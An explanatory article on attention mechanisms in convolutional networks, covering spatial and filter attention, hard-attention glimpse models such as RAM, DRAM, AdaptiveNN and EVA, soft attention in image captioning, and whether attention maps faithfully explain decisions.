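# Attention over image regions and over filters in convolutional networks

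## What attention selects in a convolutional network

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that slides small pattern detectors across its input. Attention in such a network is a part that computes, for each image, which regions or detectors should count more toward the result. In the summer of 2014, one group published a system that learned to pick which regions of an image to read, as a few earlier neural networks had done, and another group published a system that strengthened or weakened a convolutional network's own detectors. Each kind of attention produces something a person can inspect (a path of locations, a map, or a list of weights). Whether this reveals the reason for the network's decision depends a good deal on what the attention selects.

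### Filters, feature maps and positions

A filter is a small grid of learned numbers, say 3 by 3. A convolutional layer places the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each of the filter's numbers by the input value beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, and small elsewhere. The layer repeats this at every position, and the resulting grid of sums is called a feature map, or channel.

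A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. Stacked up, the maps form a block of numbers with a height, a width and one slice per filter. With 64 filters and a 32 by 32 grid of positions, the block holds 65,536 numbers. The next layer takes this block as its input, so each of its filters needs one small grid for every incoming slice. (Some papers count each of those grids as a filter. Here the word means the whole set that produces one map.)

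Attention can act on the block in two directions. Write $x_{c,i,j}$ for the response of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Spatial attention multiplies by a number that depends on the position and is the same for every filter:

$$y_{c,i,j} = m_{i,j}\,x_{c,i,j}$$

Filter attention multiplies by a number that depends on the filter and is the same at every position:

$$y_{c,i,j} = a_c\,x_{c,i,j}$$

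In both cases the network computes the multipliers from the image. In their survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021) write nearly all such mechanisms as $f(g(x), x)$, where $g$ computes the attention from the input $x$ and $f$ applies it to $x$. The selector is the part that performs $g$, and the classifier is the part that turns the selected or weighted information into a decision. The survey describes spatial attention as "where" to attend and filter attention, which it calls channel attention, as "what" to attend to. The "what" description assumes that different slices usually stand for different objects, which fits early layers poorly because their filters mostly respond to edges and stripes.

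A small example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has two filters and a 2 by 2 grid of positions, and the network reduces each map to its average before passing it to the classifier, as many networks do.

| What the network keeps | Map of filter A | Map of filter B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (4, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 1; 1, 5) | 1 | 2 |
| Only the top-left position | (4, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
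| Only filter A | (4, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when filter A has a higher average response than filter B, and "dog" otherwise. It answers "dog" when everything is kept, and "cat" when only the top-left position is kept or when filter B is switched off. Keeping only the top-left position removes B's strongest response, the 5 in the opposite corner, but leaves its weak response of 1. Switching off B removes both. Position weights can't remove B's response in the top-left corner without also weakening A's response there, and filter weights can't remove B's 5 while keeping its 1.

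A weight of one eighth on filter B also gives averages of 1 and 0.25, as the spatial selection did, so a classifier that receives only averages will treat the two cases alike.

### Hard attention, soft attention and saliency maps

Under hard attention, the network processes only the selected part. Under soft attention, it processes every part, and each part counts in proportion to its weight. In the example, if the top-left position has a weight of 1 and the other three positions have a weight of 0.5, the averages become 1 and 1.125. Filter B's response in the far corner still reaches the classifier at half strength, which is just enough to change the answer back to "dog".

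Soft and hard attention differ in which responses the network computes. A row of zeros in the table above is not enough to show hard attention, because the layer may have applied both filters to the whole image and then discarded some of the results. The network saves work only if it never computes the discarded responses. Hard attention is also more difficult to train. Networks learn by small adjustments, each of which needs an estimate of how a slightly different value would have changed the error. A soft weight can move from 0.50 to 0.51 to provide that estimate, whereas a hard choice between two places jumps from one to the other, so designers have to train it some other way, usually by trial and reward.

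In current usage, a saliency map is an importance map computed after training by analysing a finished network. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, combines a layer's feature maps with the gradients of the network's output to highlight the regions that contributed most to that output. Unlike a soft attention map, which alters the values that reach the classifier, a Grad-CAM map has no effect on the network's predictions.

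Many papers use "attention maps" for both the weights a network applies while making a prediction and the heatmaps computed afterwards to explain it. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, classify the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and related methods as "attention". They also warn that such explanations, which are derived independently of the prediction, may not reflect the model's true reasoning. That objection doesn't apply to attention weights, since the network uses them to make the prediction. But the weights may still not reflect the model's reasoning, because later layers can combine the weighted responses in ways that the weights don't show.

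### From computed saliency to the two papers of 2014

The phrase "saliency map" used to refer to a working part of a vision system. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis*, computed one before any recognition took place, to choose where to apply a slower recognition process. Their program turned a colour image into 42 feature maps: six for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for the orientation of edges. Each map recorded how much a spot differed from its surroundings. The program merged the maps into a single saliency map, moved a disc-shaped focus to its highest point, then temporarily suppressed that point so that the focus would move to the next. Itti and colleagues designed the filters by hand and fixed every parameter, so the system involved no learning.

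When 42 maps are merged, noise in the others can hide an object that stands out in only one. The program therefore scaled every map to the same maximum $M$, took the average $\bar{m}$ of the map's other local peaks, and multiplied the whole map by $(M-\bar{m})^2$. With $M = 10$, a map whose other peaks average 2 is multiplied by 64, and a map whose other peaks average 9 is multiplied by 1. Because this factor is computed from the image and applied to an entire feature map, it is filter attention by the definition above, although its rule is handwritten and the system is known for selecting places.

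On artificial displays, the focus always went first to an item with a unique colour or orientation, regardless of the number of distractors, which matches human performance. On photographs, it landed mostly on objects such as faces, flags and vehicles, though Itti and colleagues concede that there is no objective reference for which locations are the most salient. The selection did not depend on the task, so the same picture always produced the same sequence of locations.

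Larochelle and Hinton (2010), in *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, built a system that learns to choose locations in an image. Their model is a Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs and labels, rather than a convolutional network. It takes in glimpses, which are small patches of the image, often with coarser surroundings. A controller scores each candidate position, and training pushes that score towards the log-probability that the recogniser will assign to the correct label after a glimpse there. To their knowledge, it was the first working system to train the recogniser and the controller together.

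In one of Larochelle and Hinton's tests, a 15 by 15 pixel image contains a short bar near its edge, and the task is to tell whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. A symbol in the centre marks which of eight places holds the bar but carries no information about its direction. The controller receives the symbol and chooses one glimpse, and the recogniser receives only that glimpse. The trained system got all 48 possible images right. The glimpse contains what the recogniser used, but it doesn't explain why that location was chosen, because the choice depended on a symbol the recogniser never received. When Larochelle and Hinton trained the recogniser only to predict labels, and not to model its input as well, the system learned no useful features for the symbol and the error stayed at 50 percent.

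They also tested the model on 4,178 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions. With six glimpses, it reached 62.7 percent accuracy. A support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, reached 58.2 percent using whole images. But three glimpses already covered about 60 percent of the image, so the result is better evidence that the model could combine glimpses than that it could recognize an expression from a small part of the image.

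This line of work has continued. Ranzato's *On Learning Where To Look* (2014) described a system that skips uninformative parts of an image and stops early on easy images. *Fusing Foveal Fixations Using Linear Retinal Transformations and Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) cites the 2010 model as its main inspiration.

In summer 2014, Mnih, Heess and colleagues introduced the Recurrent Attention Model in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. This hard-attention network selects image regions, reading a few glimpses in sequence. Sliding filters over an entire image takes computation proportional to the number of pixels, and the model was designed to avoid that dependence and to ignore clutter outside the glimpses. A few weeks later, *Deep Networks with Internal Selective Attention through Feedback Connections*, by Stollenga, Masci and colleagues, applied attention to filters instead of regions.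 Their system, dasNet, passes the same image through a trained network several times and changes the weights on the filters between passes to correct images that the network at first gets wrong. dasNet already multiplied each feature map by a computed weight, although Guo and colleagues credit the first proposal of channel attention to a later network, SENet.

Neither group set out to explain decisions. Mnih and colleagues print the paths of the glimpses as evidence that the search avoids empty and noisy areas. Stollenga and colleagues wanted the system to check the usefulness of its filters automatically, "omitting manual inspection", which is nearly the opposite of presenting the filters for people to interpret. People have since used attention to explain decisions, and a mechanism designed to reduce computation or correct errors may serve that purpose well or badly.

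### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network's decision depended on, and plausible if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds its explanation convincing, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue for this sort of reason.

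An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though no highlight would reflect how the model reached its answer. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgment from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

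The usual alternative is a deletion test, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Wan and colleagues ran this test on several kinds of saliency map for photographs of birds. They also measured how much of the image each map highlighted, because they consider compact maps easier to read. Grad-CAM's maps covered about 23 percent of the pixels, and those of a variant, KPCA-CAM, covered about 13 percent. Deletion lowered confidence by 0.177 for Grad-CAM but only 0.127 for KPCA-CAM. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation will pass such tests perfectly, and they want faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than judged as pass or fail. They single out attention, and say the claim that it is "inherently interpretable" because it is part of the model still needs testing.

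Testing attention in a convolutional network means checking whether the selection varies with the input, whether changing the selection changes the network's decision, and whether a person can interpret the selection.

If a selector gives filter B a weight of 0.3 on every image, a fixed number could replace it. Multiplying the next layer's learned parameters for filter B's output by 0.3 and deleting the selector would give identical outputs. Such a weight may describe the network in general, but because it is the same for every image, it cannot explain why the network labeled one image "cat" and another "dog".

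A selection can also vary from image to image without affecting the classifier's answer. In the two-filter example, switching off filter B changes the answer. But if filter A's one response had been 12 instead of 4, its average would be 3, and the answer would be "cat" with or without the selection. To test whether a selection matters, one can replace its weights with others, such as equal weights or those computed for a different image, and check whether the output changes.

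Positions and filters differ most in how easily a person can interpret them. A person can lay a spatial selection over the photograph and see what it covers, at least in the lower layers. Stollenga and colleagues remark that in the highest convolutional layer of dasNet, the correspondence with positions in the image is largely lost. A filter weight does not correspond to any place on the photograph, so knowing that the network switched off filter B means little until one finds out what filter B detects.

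## Hard attention: looking at an image through glimpses

The Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) chooses each new glimpse based on the previous ones. A sensor cuts out the glimpse, a glimpse network turns it into a list of features, and a recurrent core keeps a running summary of all the glimpses so far. A location network uses that summary to choose where the next glimpse goes. After the last glimpse, a classifier uses the summary to label the image.

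### From a glimpse to a label

The sensor takes an image and a pair of coordinates, with (0, 0) at the centre and (−1, −1) at the top left corner. It cuts out several square patches around that point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. On 60 by 60 images, Mnih and colleagues used patches 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide. The smallest keeps every pixel, while the widest keeps one number for each 4 by 4 block, which blurs the surroundings.

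Such a glimpse holds 3 × 144 = 432 numbers, so eight glimpses hold 3,456, nearly as many as the 3,600 in the image. The reduction is greater for larger images, because the size of a glimpse doesn't depend on the size of the image. For 100 by 100 images, Mnih and colleagues added a fourth patch, 96 pixels wide, so eight glimpses hold 4,608 numbers, compared with 10,000 in the image.

RAM's glimpse network is fully connected, so every number in the glimpse feeds every unit of the first layer. The original RAM therefore contains no convolution. The 2014 experiments compared it with a convolutional network, and later versions added convolutions to the glimpse network. The glimpse network also receives the glimpse's coordinates, because a vertical stroke on the left of a digit is evidence for different labels than the same stroke on the right.

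The core then updates its summary. If $g_t$ is the list of features from glimpse $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, the new one is

$$h_t = \max(0,\; W_h h_{t-1} + W_g g_t + c)$$

where $W_h$, $W_g$ and $c$ are learned numbers. The summary is 256 numbers long, and RAM keeps nothing else from earlier glimpses. The location network computes a mean position from $h_t$ and draws the next location at random from a bell curve (a Gaussian) around it. The first location is purely random, because the model has read nothing yet.

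### Training a choice that has no gradient

Backpropagation, the ordinary way to train a network, multiplies derivatives along the path from the error back to each learned number. In RAM, the crop gives no useful derivative for the location. On an image 60 pixels wide, moving the location from 0.300 to 0.301 shifts the glimpse by 0.03 of a pixel. If the sensor cuts at whole pixels, the crop and the error stay the same, so the derivative is zero. A larger move brings in a new column of pixels, and the error jumps. Neither case shows which direction would reduce the error. The training data don't show this either, since they contain the correct labels but no correct locations.

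Mnih and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model draws its locations, classifies the image, and receives a reward $R$ of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule makes the drawn locations more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower:

$$\text{update} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t^i)\,\,(R^i - b_t^i)$$

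Here $M$ is the number of sampled runs, $T$ is the number of glimpses in each run, $\theta$ represents the learned parameters, and $\pi_\theta(l)$ is the probability density the model assigns to location $l$. The baseline $b$ is a learned estimate of the reward.

For a single coordinate $l$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the mean is $(l-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the model draws 0.3, the derivative is 0.1/0.01 = 10. With a baseline of 0.7, a correct label gives an update of 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3, and a step size of 0.01 moves the mean from 0.20 to 0.23, towards the sampled location. A wrong label gives an update of 10 × (0 − 0.7) = −7, which moves the mean away, to 0.13. Backpropagation can carry this update into the location network because the mean changes smoothly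 with the network's parameters, even though the crop doesn't.

The rule needs a baseline because subtracting one removes much of the noise in the updates without changing their average. If an image is so easy that every location leads to the right label, then without a baseline, drawing 0.3 gives an update of +10 and drawing 0.1 gives −10. These updates cancel over many draws, but each one moves the mean even though no location is better than another. With a baseline of 1, every update is zero.

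Some noise remains, because all the glimpses in a run share one reward. If five of them landed on the object and the sixth on an empty corner, a correct answer makes the glimpse at the corner more probable too, and only repetition over many runs corrects this.

REINFORCE trains only the location network. The label of each training image is known, so Mnih and colleagues trained the classifier, the core and the glimpse network by ordinary backpropagation. They also tried having the model pick from a fixed list of places, but found the model hard to train when the list had more than 25 places.

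### Digits, clutter and a small rival

The first tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on 28 by 28 images, with glimpses of a single 8 by 8 patch. One random glimpse gave an error of 42.85 percent. The error fell to 6.27 percent with two glimpses and 1.29 percent with six, about the same as a fully connected network that received the whole image. Six patches cover at most 384 of the image's 784 pixels. Mnih and colleagues give no figure for six random glimpses, so their results don't separate the effect of seeing more of the digit from the effect of choosing where to look.

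In the harder tests, a digit sits at a random place in a larger image, among 8 by 8 pixel fragments of other digits. The 60 by 60 images have four fragments and the 100 by 100 images have eight.

| Task | RAM | Error | Comparison network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred digits, 28 by 28 | 6 glimpses | 1.29% | Fully connected | 1.35% |
| Shifted digits, 60 by 60 | 6 glimpses | 1.86% | Convolutional | 2.31% |
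| Cluttered digits, 60 by 60 | 8 glimpses | 5.23% | Convolutional | 7.83% |
| Cluttered digits, 100 by 100 | 8 glimpses | 10.83% | Convolutional | 16.51% |

RAM made about a third fewer errors than the convolutional network at both sizes of cluttered image, which Mnih and colleagues take as a sign that RAM ignores clutter as intended. But the convolutional network was small even for 2014. It had one convolutional layer, whose filters moved five pixels at a time, followed by one fully connected layer, to roughly match RAM's number of learned parameters. The result is therefore good evidence about networks of that size but little evidence about deeper ones.

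The same design learned to play a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The reward came only when the ball reached the bottom of the screen. The best version caught the ball about 85 percent of the time, and its glimpses followed the ball near the bottom, although it was never explicitly trained to track anything.

### Convolutions inside the glimpse

Photographs need a stronger glimpse network than digits on a black background do. In *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) gave the glimpse network of their Deep Recurrent Attention Model (DRAM) three convolutional layers with 64, 64 and 128 filters. DRAM applies filters to each glimpse but never to the full-resolution image.

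DRAM also replaces the random first glimpse. A separate context network reads a shrunken copy of the whole image and suggests where to start. This made a shortcut possible, since the classifier could have learned to name the image from the shrunken copy and ignore the glimpses. Ba and colleagues prevented this by splitting the core into two layers. The lower layer receives the glimpses and feeds the classifier. The upper layer receives the lower layer's output together with the coarse view, and it sets the next location. Nothing flows back down, so the coarse view can affect the label only by changing where the glimpses fall. (A narrow route does remain, because the glimpse network receives the coordinates of each glimpse, and a location chosen from the coarse view can itself hint at the label.)

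The first test of DRAM used pairs of digits in noisy 100 by 100 images, with four glimpses per image. RAM's error was 9 percent, while DRAM's was 7 percent without the context network and 5 percent with it. When DRAM had to add two digits on an empty background, its glimpses went back and forth between them, which did not happen when it had to name the pair.

The main test was reading house numbers in Google Street View photographs. DRAM takes three glimpses per digit and continues until it outputs an end marker. On tightly cropped 54 by 54 images, a single DRAM got 5.1 percent of the numbers wrong, compared with 3.96 percent for the best convolutional network of the time. Ba and colleagues reached 3.9 percent by training a second model to read from right to left, combining it with the first, and averaging over several sampled paths. On 110 by 110 crops, where the digits fill less of the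 picture, the combined pair got 4.46 percent wrong, compared with 5.60 percent for a retrained convolutional network.

A single DRAM used at most 0.2 billion arithmetic operations per image at either size, while the convolutional network used 2.1 billion on small images and 8.5 billion on large ones. The averaged pair, which had the lowest error, used 0.7 billion and 2.2 billion, about a third and a quarter as many as the convolutional network.

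### Two remedies for noisy training

REINFORCE was still slow and erratic. Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models*, traced part of this problem to DRAM's objective, which averages the logarithm of the correct label's probability over the sampled paths. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1, even though a path that gives the correct label a probability of 0.02 has probably missed the object just as badly as one that gives it 0.01.

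The method weights each sampled path in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the correct label after following it. If three paths lead to probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, they get 1, 2 and 97 percent of the weight, and nearly all the learning comes from the path that found the object. This helps only if at least one path finds the object, which is rare early in training. So during training, a second network that receives the correct label proposes the locations. The weights then also correct for the paths having come from a different network. After training, the model no longer needs the second network.

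They tested this on digits of varying size and position in 100 by 100 images, with four glimpses. The wake-sleep model had an error of 1.62 percent, compared with 1.81 percent for the earlier method. Both methods used noise-reducing terms, which serve the same purpose as RAM's baseline. Without these terms the errors rose to 2.59 and 3.11 percent, so on this task noise reduction mattered more than the new objective. But the new method trained faster and needed fewer tricks to encourage exploration. Without such tricks, the earlier method settled on one glimpse size for every image.

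In *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019) worked out good glimpse locations in advance and trained the location network to imitate them. They counted a location as good if a glimpse there was likely to leave little uncertainty about the label. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two labels are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one of the two has a probability of 0.9.

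The content of a glimpse is unknown until the model has taken it, so the method uses guesses at the rest of the picture. It searches 1.5 million computer-generated images for ones that match the glimpses taken so far. For each candidate location, it reveals the patch at that location in each matching image, and a separate convolutional network estimates how uncertain the label would then be. The method averages these estimates across the matching images and takes the next glimpse at the location with the lowest average. It repeats this procedure for each later glimpse.

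This takes a lot of computation. Harvey and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and computing 600 sequences for one attribute took about ten days on a graphics processor. The sequences shortened later training from an average of 24,000 steps, for a model trained the same way as RAM, to 3,500 for one that also imitated them. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 86.7 to 87.1 percent.

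The two models' glimpse paths differed far more than their accuracies. Both models sent the first glimpse to the same place on every face, because they had not yet read any of the image. RAM's later glimpses fell almost evenly over the whole picture, while those of the model trained on the sequences fell on informative parts of the face. RAM was only 0.4 points less accurate, even though it had barely learned where to look and five glimpses of 16 by 16 pixels cover at most 2.6 percent of each image. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has chosen its glimpses well.

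On photographs of 200 bird species, Harvey and colleagues also tried handwritten glimpse sequences that always visited the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet in that order. Training a network to imitate these gave 52.0 percent accuracy, compared with 55.4 percent for the computed sequences. REINFORCE with a better pretraining stage reached the highest accuracy, 56.3 percent, but took 11,600 training steps, compared with 640 for the computed sequences. Harvey and colleagues suggest that errors in the computed sequences bias the training, whereas REINFORCE's gradient estimates are noisy but correct on average.

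### Full-size photographs

In 2019 Elsayed, Kornblith and Le published Saccader, a hard-attention network whose accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, came close to that of ordinary convolutional networks. Saccader uses only selected locations to label an image, but, as Harvey and colleagues point out, it chooses them by running a convolutional network over the entire image. Its designers so promoted it as easier to interpret and did not claim that it saves computation.

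Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) return to the original aim with AdaptiveNN, described in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. The model starts with a quick pass over a shrunken copy of the image, then takes sharp glimpses one at a time. After each glimpse, a value network estimates how much further glimpses would improve the answer, and the model stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces computation without retraining. Mnih and colleagues had reported preliminary success with a stopping rule in 2014.

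AdaptiveNN also has a better solution to the shared-reward problem. It credits each glimpse with the fall in error that followed it, plus a discounted share of later falls. Suppose the error (leaving out a constant factor) falls from 2.0 to 1.5 after one glimpse and to 0.4 after the next. The second glimpse receives a credit of 1.1. With a discount of one half, the first receives 0.5 plus half of 1.1, or 1.05. A glimpse at an empty corner gets no immediate credit, but it can still get discounted credit for later falls in error.

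On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached at most 79.1 percent accuracy, using 12.1 billion operations per image. AdaptiveNN, using the same network to process its glimpses, matched this accuracy with 3.37 billion. For recognising traffic signs in large photographs taken from moving cars, it reduced the computation from about 76 billion operations to about 2.7 billion, a factor of 28. It makes sense that road scenes gained the most, since the sign takes up a tiny part of the picture and an ordinary network spends most of its computation on the rest. Both comparisons are with the most accurate and computationally intensive version of the ordinary network, where the last points of accuracy require many more operations.

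Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a search task, in which they had to find particular digits among six to ten scattered over an image. AdaptiveNN found exactly the right digits about 90 percent of the time, whereas RAM and DRAM generally managed no more than about 20 percent. However, AdaptiveNN's glimpses may not fully explain its labels. Its coarse first pass initializes the same summary that produces the label, so the label can rest partly on the shrunken image, a possibility that DRAM's two-layer core was designed to rule out.

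### Accuracy under equal conditions

Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) report the most recent side-by-side comparison in *EVA*. They trained several hard-attention networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. RAM, DRAM and their own network, EVA, each took 12 glimpses. Each glimpse included a sharp 8 by 8 crop and, in some versions, a 16 by 16 crop around it.

EVA processes each glimpse with a convolutional network and has a two-layer core like DRAM's, and it adds two controls. The first adjusts the standard deviation of the randomly drawn glimpse locations. RAM keeps this fixed, whereas EVA increases it when recent prediction errors depart from their long-run average, a sign that something has changed. After training, when the correct label is unavailable, EVA uses changes in its own predictions instead. The second control is a gate that sets how much each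 new glimpse changes the summary the classifier uses.

The gaze score in the table measures similarity to the eye movements of people viewing the same images, and higher is more similar.

| Network | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, sharp crop only | 62.27% | −0.041 |
| DRAM, sharp crop only | 64.81% | −0.021 |
| Saccader | 77.80% | −0.001 |
| EVA | 79.77% | 0.064 |
| EVA without the convolutional network | 62.41% | 0.057 |
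| EVA without the spread control | 75.14% | 0.032 |
| EVA without the gate | 78.96% | 0.026 |
| EVA without either control | 69.99% | −0.023 |
| ResNet18 on the whole image | 78.00% | none |

Most of EVA's lead over RAM in accuracy comes from the convolutional network, since removing it takes EVA back to RAM's level. Removing both controls lowers accuracy by almost ten points, although removing the gate alone lowers it by less than one.

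EVA's apparent lead over ordinary convolutional networks in the last row rests on a weak baseline, since 78 percent is low for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Well-trained networks of this family have passed 90 percent since 2015. Pan and colleagues trained their convolutional baselines from scratch, used one random seed, and mention no data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images), which usually helps a lot on a dataset this small. The table ranks hard-attention networks fairly under shared conditions, but it can't show that EVA matches a well-trained network that reads the whole image.

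EVA also does not save computation here. It used about four times as many operations as the ResNet18 and took more than three times as long per image. This is unsurprising because the images have only 1,024 pixels, and 12 sharp crops already contain up to 768. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, the version of EVA built on a pretrained MobileNet reached 71.92 percent accuracy. The pretrained MobileNet alone reached 80.36 percent with a quarter of the operations. Saccader reached 75.9 percent with about 17 times MobileNet's computation, and RAM reached only 11.26 percent. AdaptiveNN saves computation on photographs, but these results show that not every hard-attention network does.

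Pan and colleagues also replaced the learned locations with others after training. With random locations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.6 to 43.5 percent for RAM and from 79.8 to 70.5 percent for EVA. With every glimpse fixed on one corner, both fell below 20 percent. The learned locations help, but a strong convolutional network inside the glimpse can do much to compensate for poorly chosen ones, at least when the crops are large compared with the image.

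### Similarity to human gaze

Pan and colleagues argue that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and human-like looking, because a network with strong features depends less on well-placed glimpses. The results in the table partly support this. EVA with the convolutional network but neither control is more accurate than RAM, and its gaze score is below zero. However, the full EVA has both higher accuracy and a slightly higher gaze score than EVA without the convolutional network. With a single random seed, differences of a few hundredths in the gaze score may well be due to chance.

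The scores are also small in absolute terms. The gaze score averages four measures of similarity, scaled so that human paths score 1 and staring at a corner scores 0. It then subtracts the score for always staring at the centre, because people tend to look towards the centre of a picture, and adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for human-like movement, such as jumps of a similar length. The bonus can't be negative, so EVA's glimpses, which scored 0.064, beat staring at the centre by at most 0.064. Gazeformer, a network trained directly on human eye movements, scored only 0.068, so the test may leave little room to do well on such tiny pictures.

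Wang and colleagues got a much stronger result for AdaptiveNN on larger photographs. About 60 people had viewed each picture freely for five seconds, and the test measured how often their gaze fell inside the patches that AdaptiveNN selected. On a scale where random patches score 0 and patches placed by following one viewer's gaze score 1, AdaptiveNN scored above 1, though it was trained using only ImageNet labels. Simple fixed rules and heatmaps from ordinary networks scored between −0.1 and 0.4. A score above 1 is possible because each person's gaze is partly idiosyncratic, while a model that tends to select faces and hands covers the places where most people look. The test ignores the order of the glimpses, and a path that resembles a person's is plausible but not necessarily faithful.

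## Soft attention maps and learned crops

RAM has to be trained by reinforcement learning because a small shift of its crop usually leaves the error unchanged. Soft attention takes a weighted average over all positions instead of choosing one. This average changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary backpropagation can train the part of the network that sets the weights along with the rest.

### From a choice to a weighted average

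Let $a_i$ be the list of features at position $i$. The selector gives each position a score $e_i$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network adds up the features in proportion to them:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i\,a_i$$

The result $z$ has one number per filter, so the whole grid shrinks to a single list.

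In an example with three positions, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and a single feature has values of 6, 2 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the weighted sum of the feature values is 4.57. Raising the first score from 2 to 2.1 increases the sum to 4.66.

The derivative of $z$ with respect to a score is $\alpha_i(a_i - z)$, which is 0.95, −0.63 and −0.32 for the three positions. If a larger $z$ would reduce the error, training raises the first score and lowers the other two. One pass over the image gives every position its own correction, whereas a hard selector would have to sample positions many times and compare the rewards. The three derivatives sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

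Softmax weights never reach exactly zero. Different values and weights can also produce the same average. For example, equal weights on a 6 and a 0 give 3, as does full weight on a 3.

### A new map for every word

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) used such averages to write captions for photographs. A convolutional network trained on ImageNet turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 positions, each with 512 features. A recurrent network then produces the caption one word at a time, and the selector computes a new set of 196 weights before each word. The selector scores each position using the features there and the recurrent network's summary of the caption so far.

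Many earlier systems reduced the image to a single list of features from the top of a convolutional network. Xu and colleagues instead took a separate list for each part of the image from a lower layer, and used attention weights to emphasize the parts that matter for the next word. They wanted the model to be able to select any region, including ones that an object detector would miss.

The caption also depends on information other than the weighted features. The recurrent network's starting state is computed from the plain average of all 196 lists, so it includes information from the whole photograph before the selector computes any weights. The network also uses the words already written to predict the next one. In the soft version, the model computes another number between 0 and 1 before each word and multiplies the entire weighted sum by it. If this number is 0.1, the sum has little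 influence on the word, but the map of weights looks the same as it would if the number were 1.

Xu and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushes each position's weights to sum to about 1 over the whole caption. A ten-word caption has only ten units of weight to spread across 196 positions, so the sums can't all reach 1, and in practice the penalty evens them out. A region may therefore receive weight at one word partly because it received little at the others. Xu and colleagues found the penalty raised the scores and made the captions richer.

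For comparison, they trained a hard version that treats the weights as probabilities, samples one position per word, and passes only that position's features to the recurrent network. They trained it using REINFORCE with a baseline and a term that favours spread-out probabilities. For about half of the training images, they replaced the sampled features with the weighted average to stabilise training. The convolutional network still processes the whole photograph, so only the recurrent network's input is limited to one position.

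The soft version's weighted sum equals the average of what the hard version would pass on over many draws. Where the recurrent network responds almost linearly, its response to this average is roughly the average of its responses to the separate draws, so the soft version approximates averaging over every possible choice.

The table compares both with a log-bilinear caption model, which has no attention over positions. BLEU-4 and METEOR measure overlap with human captions, and BLEU-4 does so using sequences of up to four words. Higher scores are better.

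| Photographs | Measure | Log-bilinear | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | BLEU-4 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Flickr8k | METEOR | 17.31 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | BLEU-4 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Flickr30k | METEOR | 16.88 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO | BLEU-4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| COCO | METEOR | 20.03 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

The soft version was easier to train, but the hard version had higher BLEU-4 scores on all three collections, and the METEOR scores were mixed. It's hard to say how much either kind of attention contributed, because the log-bilinear model also generates language differently and Xu and colleagues report no version of their own model with equal weights. They suspect that the large METEOR gain on COCO came partly from the training penalties and the lower-level features.

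### Crops that pass gradients

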